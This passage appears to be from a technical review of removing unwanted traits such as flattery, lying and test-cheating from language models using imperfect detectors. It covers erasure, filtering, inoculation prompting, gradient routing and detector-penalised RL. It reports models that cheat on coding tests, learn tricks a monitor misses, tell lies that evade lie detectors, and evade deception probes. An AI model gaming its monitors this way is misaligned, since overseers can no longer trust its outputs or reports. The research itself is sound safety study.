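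Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a sound method should have left them unchanged. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever the concept was correlated with the task label, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Stopping earlier could be worse, because INLP could by then have taught the classifier to use the concept it was supposed to remove. In a synthetic task where the concept was sentence length and its label agreed with the task label 80% of the time, changing the length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when accuracy began to fall. Adversarial training, in which a model learns its task while a probe learns to predict the concept, also made a clean classifier start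 using the concept.

Later methods do less damage. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if texts with and without the concept have the same average representation. It then derives the smallest change that makes the averages equal. For a yes-or-no concept, this change removes a single direction, without the repeated steps that destroyed the representation under INLP.

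*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that equalising averages still has a drawback when the trait and the wanted quality tend to occur together, as flattery and warmth do. In the earlier example, 90% of flattering responses are warm but only 46% of clean ones are. Suppose that flattering and clean responses have the same average representation among warm responses, and also among plain ones. Their overall averages can then be equal only if warm and plain responses have the same average too, in which case a linear classifier could not detect warmth. A method that equalises the overall averages must therefore either erase the linear signal for warmth or leave flattery detectable among equally warm responses.

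He and colleagues found the predicted leak in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, a classifier for tubes did worse than a guess from the diagnosis alone, so a standard audit would have found nothing wrong. But tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative equalises the averages within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the task performance lost under LEACE, with about the same leakage within diagnoses. A developer who used it against flattery would need labels for both flattery and warmth, and would have to accept that warmth still gives some information about flattery.

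Nonlinear classifiers can often recover a concept after linear erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains a network to compress each representation into a form that is independent of the concept but sufficient to rebuild the original once the concept is supplied. The method is guaranteed to erase the concept completely and lose nothing else if the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. The paper notes that otherwise the two goals cannot both be fully met, although in a simulation small departures from independence caused only small losses. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) limits the damage by keeping edited representations close to those that natural inputs produce. Its best version set the state of the art for nonlinear erasure in tests covering 119 settings and 13 language models.

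Image generators show where the damage tends to fall. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) measured how often a classifier recognised the requested subject after a method called ESD had erased "cat" from a generator:

| Requested subject | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 14% |
| Panther | 84% | 42% |
| Lynx | 94% | 75% |
| Tiger | 100% | 94% |
| House | 100% | 100% |

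A developer who checked only houses would have found no side effects. After erasing flattery, a developer would need to check for side effects on encouragement, sympathy and deserved praise.

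## Filtering or marking training examples with an imperfect classifier

Before training starts, a developer can delete or mark the examples that a detector flags. Either way, the result depends heavily on how many of the unflagged examples have the trait, and even a good detector can miss many of these.

### What a filter leaves behind

A filter keeps the flattering examples that the detector misses and the clean ones that it leaves unflagged. If π is again the prevalence of flattery, the share of kept examples that flatter is

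P(T=1 | W=0) = (1 − sensitivity) × π / [(1 − sensitivity) × π + specificity × (1 − π)]

This is one minus the negative predictive value. The arithmetic is easier in odds, the number of flattering examples for each clean one. Filtering multiplies the odds by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 0.20 / 0.95 for the running detector. It therefore divides the odds by 4.75 at any prevalence. For 10,000 examples:

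| Prevalence of flattery | Examples kept | Flattering examples kept | Share of kept examples that flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,750 | 200 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5,750 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 95% | 2,375 | 1,900 | 80% |

A dataset could plausibly have 95% prevalence. For example, a developer might fine-tune a new model on conversations from an older chatbot that flattered nearly everybody. To reduce flattery to 10% of the dataset, a filter has to cut the odds of flattery from 19 to 1/9, a factor of 171. With a specificity of 0.95, the detector can miss at most 0.56% of flattering examples, so it needs a sensitivity of about 99.4%. Better specificity hardly helps, because a detector with no false alarms would still need a sensitivity of about 99.4%.

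Language-model judges tend to be wrong about the same responses, so when several are used in turn as detectors, each additional one removes less flattery than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, three detectors like the one in the running example would reduce flattery from 95% to 15%, and a fourth would reduce it to 4%.

Filtering also leaves the association between flattery and warmth intact. In the earlier example, where 18% of warm responses and 2% of plain ones flattered, the odds of flattery were about 11 times higher for warm responses. The filter divides both odds by 4.75, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The filtered training data contains less flattery, but most of what remains is still in warm responses.

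Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested a filter with low sensitivity. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on transcripts of coding tasks. In half of the transcripts, the model that wrote them had cheated to get a passing score. They labelled a random 20% of the cheating transcripts and none of the honest ones. By the formula, deleting the labelled transcripts leaves a dataset in which 44% of transcripts contain cheating, which matches the figure they report. The model trained on this dataset and the model trained on all the data with no precautions were the only two in the comparison that cheated on more than about 5% of test tasks.

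The number of missed examples may matter as much as their share. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites research on deliberately poisoned data which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If that also holds for missed examples, a filter that leaves 2.3% flattery in the data becomes less adequate as the dataset grows. Developers can use a stricter filter, but it also discards more data. In the paper's example, a classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of its target, but only 44% of its flags were correct, and filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data.

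### Asking for the trait during training

Filtering out flattering examples also discards anything useful they teach. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples and adds an instruction requesting the unwanted trait, such as "Flatter the user", to the training prompts. The developer fine-tunes as usual, then removes the instruction when deploying the model. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

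Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this on traits that are easy to see. They rewrote answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish on new prompts but still often wrote in capitals. An equivalent instruction about capitals suppressed the capitals instead of the Spanish.

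They also tested using perfect labels to decide which examples get the instruction. Half of the answers in another dataset were in Spanish and half in French. They added the instruction only to the Spanish half, and the model reliably learned to answer in French.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same main title, tested the instruction in four settings. In one, the training data were programs that passed their tests by cheating. In another, they were mathematics solutions in which the correct answer always matched the user's guess, so a model could learn either to solve the problem or to agree with the user. In all four settings, the instruction reduced the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing what the model learned about the task.

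#### The instruction as a covariate

Inoculation resembles adjusting a reward model for a flattery label W and then setting W to zero. In inoculation, the outcome is the text of the response, the instruction accounts for the flattery in that text, and removing the instruction corresponds to setting W to zero.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula. Let q be the probability of a response in the training data, π₀ its probability under the starting model without the instruction, and π₁ its probability with the instruction. Ordinary training has to raise the log-probability of the response by log(q/π₀). Training with the instruction only has to raise it by

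log(q/π₁) = log(q/π₀) − log(π₁/π₀)

The last term is the part that the instruction explains.

Suppose that 95% of the training responses contain flattery and that the starting model flatters in 10% of its responses. Ordinary training has to multiply the odds of flattery by 171. If an instruction raises the model's rate of flattery to 90%, training with that instruction only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. Even if this whole change carried over to prompts without the instruction, the model would flatter in 19% of its responses instead of 95%. With a weaker instruction that produced flattery half the time, the model would flatter in 68% of its responses to prompts without the instruction.

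As this predicts, Wichers and colleagues found that, in their settings, instructions which drew more of the unwanted behaviour from the starting model were generally better at preventing the model from learning it, although the correlation was noisy.

### Where the comparison with adjustment breaks down

Inoculation works even when the same instruction is attached to every training example. In a regression, a covariate with the same value in every row is useless, because its effect cannot be separated from the intercept. The instruction still has an effect because the model learned what it means in earlier training, whereas a regression learns a covariate's effect only from the data.

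Two of Tan and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. In the first, they fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Telling the model that the code often contains a subtle error prevented much of this effect, while a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors did not. In the second, they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The same procedure with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

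The method therefore needs a trait that the developer can name and the model can already produce on request. Wichers and colleagues say that the developer must know the behaviour in advance. They also found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that its benefit sometimes shrank with longer training.

#### Conditionalisation

If the same instruction naming an unwanted trait accompanies every training example, the model may make everything it learns depend on that instruction, including the wanted behaviour. This is called conditionalisation. In regression terms, the model attributes effects of both D and T to W.

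Words added to training prompts can affect what a model learns even when they are unrelated to the trait. In replications of seven inoculation experiments, some runs added an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus, to every training prompt. Removing the sentence often weakened what the model had learned, although in the Spanish and capitals experiment the irrelevant sentences made both habits generalise better. Rewording the inoculation instruction in many ways usually restored the wanted behaviour, but it often restored the unwanted one too.

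Conditionalisation complicates the evidence for inoculation. If a model flatters less once the instruction is removed, it may have tied the flattery specifically to the instruction, or the change of prompt may have weakened everything it learned. Evidence that the wanted trait survived at full strength would favour the first explanation.

#### A trait that comes back

Setting W to zero in an adjusted regression leaves no flattery that could reappear, but a model trained with an inoculation instruction has still learned to flatter when the prompt calls for it, and other prompts may have the same effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. After inoculation with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have, no model identified as Hitler without a system prompt. With the instruction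 restored, the rate was 90%. On a broader set of questions, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2%, but some evaluation prompts raised the rate to 13%.

Replacing the instruction's ordinary words with an invented one doesn't prevent this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model a special token for marking unsafe training data. The model's misalignment score on one set of questions rose from 0.21 by default to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine. Even a negated version of the training instruction often brought the behaviour back.

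A developer can't find all such prompts by looking for similar wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity under new prompts with its activity under the training instruction. The more similar the activity, the more of the suppressed behaviour came back, and this measure predicted the return better than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

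#### Flattery is a hard case

To lose a trait like writing in Spanish or in capital letters, a model only has to stop doing it, but a model that stops agreeing with a user's false claim must also give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested this on greatest common divisor problems designed to rule out shortcuts, and found that inoculation rarely produced genuine correction.

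One possible reason is that the user's guess was right in every example of the mathematics data that Wichers and colleagues used, so the data included no example of a good response to a wrong guess. Regression has the same difficulty. If every response in a dataset were flattering, an analyst could set W to zero, but the prediction would be an extrapolation to a kind of response that nobody had observed.

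### Marking some examples and leaving others clean

Conditionalisation and the return of the trait are both less of a problem if W varies, meaning that the model also sees clean examples without the instruction. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, call this stratified inoculation prompting. They built six training sets in which every response had a wanted trait and 95% also had an unwanted one. One set paired self-introductions with sycophancy, another paired French with capital letters, and three paired a harmless habit with dangerous advice.

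Their method has three parts:

1. Every response with the unwanted trait gets the same instruction requesting it.
2. The clean responses get varied prompts that do not request the trait. Some are neutral, some are irrelevant statements, and some forbid the trait.
3. The clean responses repeat until they fill 25% of the roughly 5,000 training places, although only 250 of them are distinct.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured leakage, the average score (0 to 100) for the unwanted trait under prompts that do not request it. For sycophancy, leakage was 51 when all examples had the instruction. Giving the clean 5% varied prompts instead reduced it to 30, and repeating them reduced it to about 25. In the French experiment, the wanted trait had also been partly tied to the instruction. Under an ordinary prompt, the model scored 53 out of 100 for French when every example had the instruction, and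 66 when the clean 5% had varied prompts.

#### Missed detections and false alarms

To test how label errors affect the method, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some responses with their counterparts while leaving the prompts in place. For a missed detection, they put a response with the unwanted trait under an ordinary prompt. For a false alarm, they put a clean response under the instruction. The table gives average leakage across the six training sets:

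| Share of the affected group with the wrong response | Leakage with missed detections | Leakage with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

Dymkiewicz and colleagues point out that false alarms altered three times as many training places as missed detections at each error rate, because the group with the instruction was three times as large as the clean group. At a 50% error rate, about 1,875 false alarms reduced leakage by 2.3 points, while about 625 missed detections raised it by 36.5. The first missed detections raised leakage the most per error. Replacing about a dozen of the 250 distinct clean examples added 7.3 points.

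Most of this asymmetry follows from the share derived for filtering, P(T=1 | W=0), which is the share of unflagged examples that have the trait. Users send prompts without the instruction, so their prompts are most like the unflagged examples, and what the model learns from those examples depends on this share. A missed detection raises the share directly. A false alarm can raise it only by taking a clean example out of the unflagged group, and the experiment kept that group the same size and entirely clean. False alarms instead changed how the model learned to behave under the instruction, and users never see that behavior.

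This share does not explain all the leakage, since 22.4 points remained when every label was correct. Some of the trait evidently spreads from the examples with the instruction.

The percentages in the table describe the contents of each group after sorting, not a detector's error rates. When 95% of examples have the trait, a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 produces a clean group that is half contaminated, the worst case that Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested. The detector in the running example would produce one that is 80% contaminated. To keep contamination to 5%, a detector with the same specificity would need a sensitivity of about 99.7%.

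By contrast, such data cannot produce many false alarms, because only 500 examples are clean. Only 25 of the 7,625 examples flagged by the detector in the running example would be clean. Even if it flagged all 500, they would make up 6% of the flagged group.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore recommend treating an example as clean only when the classifier is highly confident, and adding the instruction to every uncertain one. This rule does less harm here than in filtering, because flagged examples stay in the training data and still teach the wanted trait. They also trained models on the 250 clean examples alone. A single pass taught much less of the wanted trait. Repeating the examples to match the full training budget taught more, but 287 of 600 responses in the financial advice setting then failed a basic validity check.

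The errors in these experiments were random. A real detector would miss subtle flattery more often than obvious flattery, and the clean group would then contain repeated examples of subtle flattery under ordinary prompts. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not test this kind of error.

#### Traits that nobody labelled

In April 2026, researchers tried marking only some of the examples in a more evenly mixed dataset with the instruction. All the responses had a harmless habit, such as writing in capitals, and half were also malicious, sycophantic or full of invented facts. Marking only the bad half suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as marking every example, and preserved more of the capitals. When the harmless habit was citing sources, it made little difference.

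Training on one unwanted trait also increased others. For example, models trained on malicious responses became more sycophantic. The researchers then repeated the experiment without telling the labelling process which trait to look for. The instruction came either from another language model, which searched for suspicious examples and wrote it, or from features of the model's internal activity. Both methods suppressed the trait in the data but sometimes failed to stop the others from increasing. Each result comes from a single training run and 20 test questions per trait, so small differences mean little.

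This failure has no close counterpart in the theory of misclassification. A regression can adjust for labels that are often wrong. But if training on malicious examples also made a model flatter people, the flattery would be a side effect of training that could occur even if every label was correct and no example contained flattery.

### Confining the trait to parameters that can be removed

A third approach uses the label to decide which parts of the model an example can change. In gradient routing, the developer reserves a small set of parameters for the trait, directs the updates from flagged examples into that set, and deletes it after training. Shilov and colleagues tested a version called selective gradient masking. It sorts the data into three groups:

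- Examples that the classifier confidently flags go through the whole model, but only the reserved parameters change.
- Examples that it confidently considers clean go through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- All other examples train the whole model in the ordinary way. This group contains the missed detections.

In their first experiment, the trait was knowledge of Spanish. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. To measure how much Spanish the rest of the model learned from the unlabelled stories, they estimated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same level. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words)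 but retained as much as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. With up to 40% unlabelled, the figure stayed between 0.5% and 2%. For a filter it is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

Shilov and colleagues also varied sensitivity and specificity together. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering at almost every combination with imperfect sensitivity. When sensitivity was perfect, filtering removed just as much. In most cases, masking also made the model somewhat worse at English.

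A second experiment used the errors of a real classifier. They trained a larger model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Some biology also appears in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same performance, so a high figure means that the model lost more:

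| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Also filter out related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Filtering improved general knowledge because the saved computation went to training on other articles. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did much less damage to related subjects. Restoring that knowledge after masking took 350 steps of fine-tuning on biology, the same as after the strict filter and seven times as many as after a standard method for removing a subject from a trained model.

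#### Why unlabelled examples do less harm

In a regression, the label is the only information about flattery, so a flattering response that the detector misses adds to the residual confounding no matter how closely it resembles the flattery the detector caught.

A neural network takes the response itself as input. Once the labelled examples have trained the reserved parameters to handle Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story activates those parameters too. They already predict much of the text, and further updates tend to strengthen them instead of building the same knowledge elsewhere, an effect called absorption. In effect, the network infers the missing label from the text. The adjusted reward model could do the same, which made the label useless to it.

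Shilov and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring the size of the updates that unlabelled stories produced. Spanish stories changed the reserved parameters much more than English ones did. But the remaining parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish they retained. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates may also matter.

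Both experiments concern knowledge of a subject, and the largest model had 254 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but that is a short range from which to predict how a large model would behave. Spanish is also unusually easy to isolate because it has its own vocabulary, whereas flattery uses the same words as deserved praise.

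#### Routing behaviour instead of knowledge

Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to behaviour in much larger models. Their method adds two sets of new parameters to a finished model. Flagged examples change only the first set, while unflagged examples change both. The developer deletes the first set after training.

They used it on the coding transcripts described earlier, in which only 20% of the cheating had a label. At the end, they instructed each model to cheat:

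| Training method | Share of tasks on which the model cheated when told to |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | about 30% |
| Perfect filtering | about 30% |
| Both parameter sets trained on everything, one deleted | about 80% |
| Gradient routing | 0% |

The routed model also solved about as many tasks honestly as the one trained on perfectly filtered data. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring an instruction to cheat isn't always desirable, and they use the test only to show how strongly the method suppresses cheating. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods cheated little, so the test could not show a clear advantage for routing. Each method had one training run and 99 test tasks.

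The labelled transcripts were a random sample of the cheating, which makes absorption easier. Ward and colleagues tested systematic errors in reinforcement learning. In one small environment, a model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for using filler words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged every filler word except "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged responses, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. Filtering did no better on average across six such environments. Models trained without the flagged responses still used tricks, but almost only those that the monitor could not detect. With routing, the models used both detectable and undetectable tricks during training, and deleting the reserved parameters removed most of both. However, the routing tests also penalised flagged responses in a small part of the training.

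Ward and colleagues offer two possible explanations other than absorption. The first is that a model that already earns its reward from a detectable trick gains less reward by discovering an undetectable one, though this can't explain the results with fixed transcripts. The second is that the reserved parameters may act like an inoculation instruction, making cheating likely during training so that each undetected case causes only a small update to the other parameters. If this were the whole explanation, an inoculation adapter, which is a removable set of parameters trained on the labelled cheating first and then frozen, should have worked as well as routing. Routing did better in the transcript experiment. But Ward and colleagues did not clearly see the separation in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues had found.

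Routing also has drawbacks. Unflagged examples train both sets of parameters, so the model may store part of a useful skill in the set that the developer later deletes. In some environments, the routed model did worse at the intended task than a model trained with a penalty. Routing also fails to remove undetected behaviour if what the reserved parameters learn from the flagged examples doesn't apply to that behaviour. For example, if the detector catches only effusive compliments, the reserved parameters might learn to represent exclamation marks and superlatives. The rest of the model would then learn to agree quietly with a user's bad idea, and would still do so after the deletion.

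## Penalising a label whose errors the model can learn

In the experiment by Ward and colleagues where a model learned to say "indeed" in every response, the monitor's sensitivity fell almost to zero, although nobody had changed the monitor.

When flagged outputs are penalised, reinforcement learning shifts a model's outputs towards those the detector misses. Classical measurement error theory does not allow for this shift, because it treats the detector's sensitivity and specificity as fixed.

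Suppose raters at first like the lies a detector misses no more than the lies it catches, so its error is nondifferential. Once training penalises flags, missed lies earn more reward than caught ones, so they become a larger share of the model's lies. The detector's sensitivity is therefore lower for the new version of the model than for the old one, which makes its error differential. The difference between the two versions' flag rates then no longer equals J times the difference in how often they lie.

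### A model that stays close to its starting point

Suppose half of a model's outputs are lies, and a detector flags 80% of the lies and none of the truthful outputs. The developer subtracts β from the reward for each flag and adds a KL penalty of strength κ, so training maximises

average reward − κ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. The best policy has an exact formula. If r(y) is the reward for an output y, the probability of that output becomes

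π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/κ) / Z

where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The objective can be rewritten as κ log Z − κ KL(π ‖ π*), and Z does not depend on π, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

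The penalty's effect depends on whether the detector's errors are fixed or random. If they are fixed, the detector always catches the same four fifths of the lies the model can tell and never catches the rest. Out of 100 outputs before training, 50 are truthful, 40 are lies it catches and 10 are lies it misses. A very large penalty eliminates the 40 and leaves the other 60 in their old proportions, so 10 in 60, or 17%, of the trained model's outputs are lies, and the detector flags none of them.

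If the errors are random, every lie has an 80% chance of a flag each time the model tells it. Every lie then costs 0.8β on average, and a large enough penalty drives lying to zero. The table compares the two cases:

| Penalty β as a multiple of κ | Lies with random errors | Lies with fixed errors | Sensitivity after training with fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 31% | 33% | 60% |
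| 2 | 17% | 24% | 35% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 17% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 17% | 0.02% |

The two detectors have the same sensitivity, specificity and J before training, and small penalties give similar results with both. When the errors are fixed, J falls with sensitivity until the label has no further effect. The rule that a positive J drives the trait towards zero assumes that J stays constant. A developer who tracked only flags would see them fall from 40% of outputs to none and might conclude that the model had stopped lying.

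When the label's errors are fixed, a very large penalty reduces the trait no further than filtering does. If half the examples in a dataset have the trait, deleting the flagged examples also leaves the trait at 17%.

Most detectors will fall between the two cases and catch some kinds of lie more often than others. If the detector flags one kind with probability s and truthful outputs with probability f, the average penalty is β(s − f) higher for that kind of lie than for the truth, where s − f is J for that kind. A large enough penalty eliminates every kind with a positive J, however small, but leaves any kind for which J is zero or negative. The result therefore depends on the lies that the detector handles worst, and its average sensitivity may be a poor guide to its performance on them.

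### When raters prefer the lies that get through

So far, undetected lies have earned the same reward as the truth. Suppose instead that raters prefer these lies, and so give them 2κ more reward. The formula then multiplies their weight relative to the truth by e², or about 7.4. The 10 undetected lies now weigh as much as 74 truthful outputs, compared with 50 actual truthful outputs, so lies make up 60% of the trained model's outputs. That is up from 50% before training, but below the 88% that training without a detector would produce.

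If the penalty is large enough to eliminate all flagged lies, and a is the extra approval that undetected lies earn, training multiplies the odds of lying by

(1 − sensitivity) × e^(a/κ)

When a is 2κ, training increases lying if sensitivity is below 86.5%, whatever share of outputs were lies at the start. For a model that starts at 50%, the final shares are:

| Sensitivity | Extra approval of κ | Extra approval of 2κ | Extra approval of 4κ |
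|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35% | 60% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 2.6% | 7% | 35% |

Halving the KL penalty has the same effect as doubling the extra approval, so each step to the right also shows the effect of letting the model move further from its starting point. A sensitivity that is adequate under a strong KL penalty can be far too low under a weak one.

### Do real errors repeat?

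A classifier that mislabels a text will mislabel it the same way every time. Its errors can still behave like random errors if the texts it mislabels have nothing in common that a model could learn.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured how strongly a verifier's errors cluster. A small Qwen model wrote eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems, and the verifier's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. With that correlation, eight answers carry about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent answers. The correlation depended on the form of the answer, and was near zero for answers with units but 0.69 for answers with square roots.

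Some of this clustering may come from the difficulty of the problems, which Xin did not separate from the form of the answers. During training, a model can change how it writes an answer but cannot choose an easier problem, so it cannot learn to exploit errors that cluster only on hard problems.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem about light-tailed errors assumes that the error is independent of true quality, but they say that real rewards seem to violate this condition.

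### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to tell lies that the detector misses. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 questions, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicts information in the prompt. They trained their detector, a probe on the model's internal activity, on 5% of the examples.

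The detector affected only the preference labels. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. These scores represent a cheap rater who prefers undetected lies, and an expensive rater who checks flagged answers and prefers the truth. For each pair of answers, a random draw weighted by the scores decided which was labelled as preferred. An undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie beat it 12% of the time.

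Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these labels in two ways. Their off-policy method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from the existing pairs of answers. In their on-policy method, GRPO, the model writes its own answers and a reward model fitted to the labels scores them.

With on-policy training, the share of deceptive answers jumped above 85% once the detector's sensitivity fell below about 0.7 to 0.75. With off-policy training it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic sensitivities. Three of the trained models, tested on the same 100 prompts, gave these results:

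| Training method | Sensitivity during labelling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

The off-policy results are closer to what classical theory would predict. If a model lied exactly as often as the labels favoured lies, its lying rate would rise in a straight line from 12% with a perfect detector to 73% with one that caught nothing. Cundy and Gleave found that off-policy training came much closer to such a line than on-policy training did. The answers in the off-policy dataset never change, so the detector's error rates on them stay fixed.

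Cundy and Gleave used a KL penalty to keep the model close to the reference model, the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. The penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. At a sensitivity of about 0.7, deception fell towards zero as they strengthened the penalty, but when they reduced its coefficient below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a sensitivity of about 0.9, the coefficient made much less difference.

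The formula for the best policy matches the direction of these results, but at high sensitivity it predicts far more lying than they show. The default KL coefficient was 0.1 and an undetected lie earned 1 point more than the truth, so a/κ was about 10 and the formula multiplies the weight of undetected lies by about 22,000. Even with a sensitivity of 0.99, a model that initially lied in 10% of its answers would end up lying in 96%.

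The honest models had therefore not found the policy with the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave suggest that at high sensitivity the preference data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn that raters preferred them. When they used a stronger reward model with access to the true scores, the trained models generally lied more at the same sensitivity. So some of the honesty in these experiments depended on a flaw in the reward model, and a developer who improved the reward model could end up training a less honest model.

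#### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave expected larger reward models to learn the preference for undetected lies from fewer examples, which could make the problem worse. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with on-policy training of Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL coefficient during training so that every model ended about equally far from its reference model.

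The larger models lied less. When the detector had a sensitivity of 0.99 during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The Llama trend was robust at sensitivities of 0.8 and above, although the largest model had only one run, and the Qwen trend was noisier. To compare models, Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the same strict cut-off to every model and counted a lie as detected only if the detector's score passed it. Their figures may therefore include some lies that the looser cut-off used in labelling would have caught.

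Better reward models did not explain the improvement. At sensitivities of 0.8 and below, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly, and at higher sensitivities there was no clear trend. But the larger reference models lied less to begin with. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a regression for each of 14 sets of experiments. In 12 of them, the effect of the reference model's own deception did not differ significantly from the effect of the reward model's preference for undetected lies.

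The starting model matters this much in the formula too, because training multiplies its existing odds of lying. Even a perfect detector would not have produced an honest reference model in this set-up. Fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the answers labelled as preferred, and about one in eight of those is a lie even at a sensitivity of 0.99, because a detected lie is still labelled as preferred 12% of the time.

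#### Detectors trained on other data

False alarms rose sharply when the detector's training data came from somewhere else. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and used them on DolusChat. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the detectors flagged these shares of honest answers:

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
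| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not reported |

For Qwen, changing the dataset reduced J from 0.88 to between 0.23 and 0.47. A similar problem arose within DolusChat when the detector had learned from other models' answers but judged the trained model's. At high sensitivity, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

These false alarms had little effect on how much the models lied. An honest answer with a flag went to the expensive rater and received its usual score, so false alarms mainly took up the rater's time. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a version without the expensive rater, in which every flagged answer scores −1. False alarms then directly penalise honest answers, and they warn that this version matches the original only when false alarms are rare. Yet they found no loss of honesty in their own test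 with the MASK detector, even with false-alarm rates of up to about 50%. As in the inoculation experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, missed detections did much more harm than false alarms.

Both studies kept the detector out of the reinforcement learning. Research that Hollinsworth and colleagues cite found that models can learn to evade a deception probe when developers put it directly into the reward. A strong enough KL penalty or weight on the probe prevented this.

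### Delay, plateau and collapse

A lie detector's errors are hard to control in an experiment, so in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. As in the earlier experiments with noisy rewards, the unwanted trait is a wrong answer, so a false alarm means the verifier rejects a correct answer.

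They call an error random if, once it is known whether the answer is correct, the error depends on neither the problem nor the response. A systematic error does depend on them, for example because the verifier accepts any response that contains a certain word. The models started with an accuracy of about 20% and ended with these accuracies on new problems:

| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
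|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
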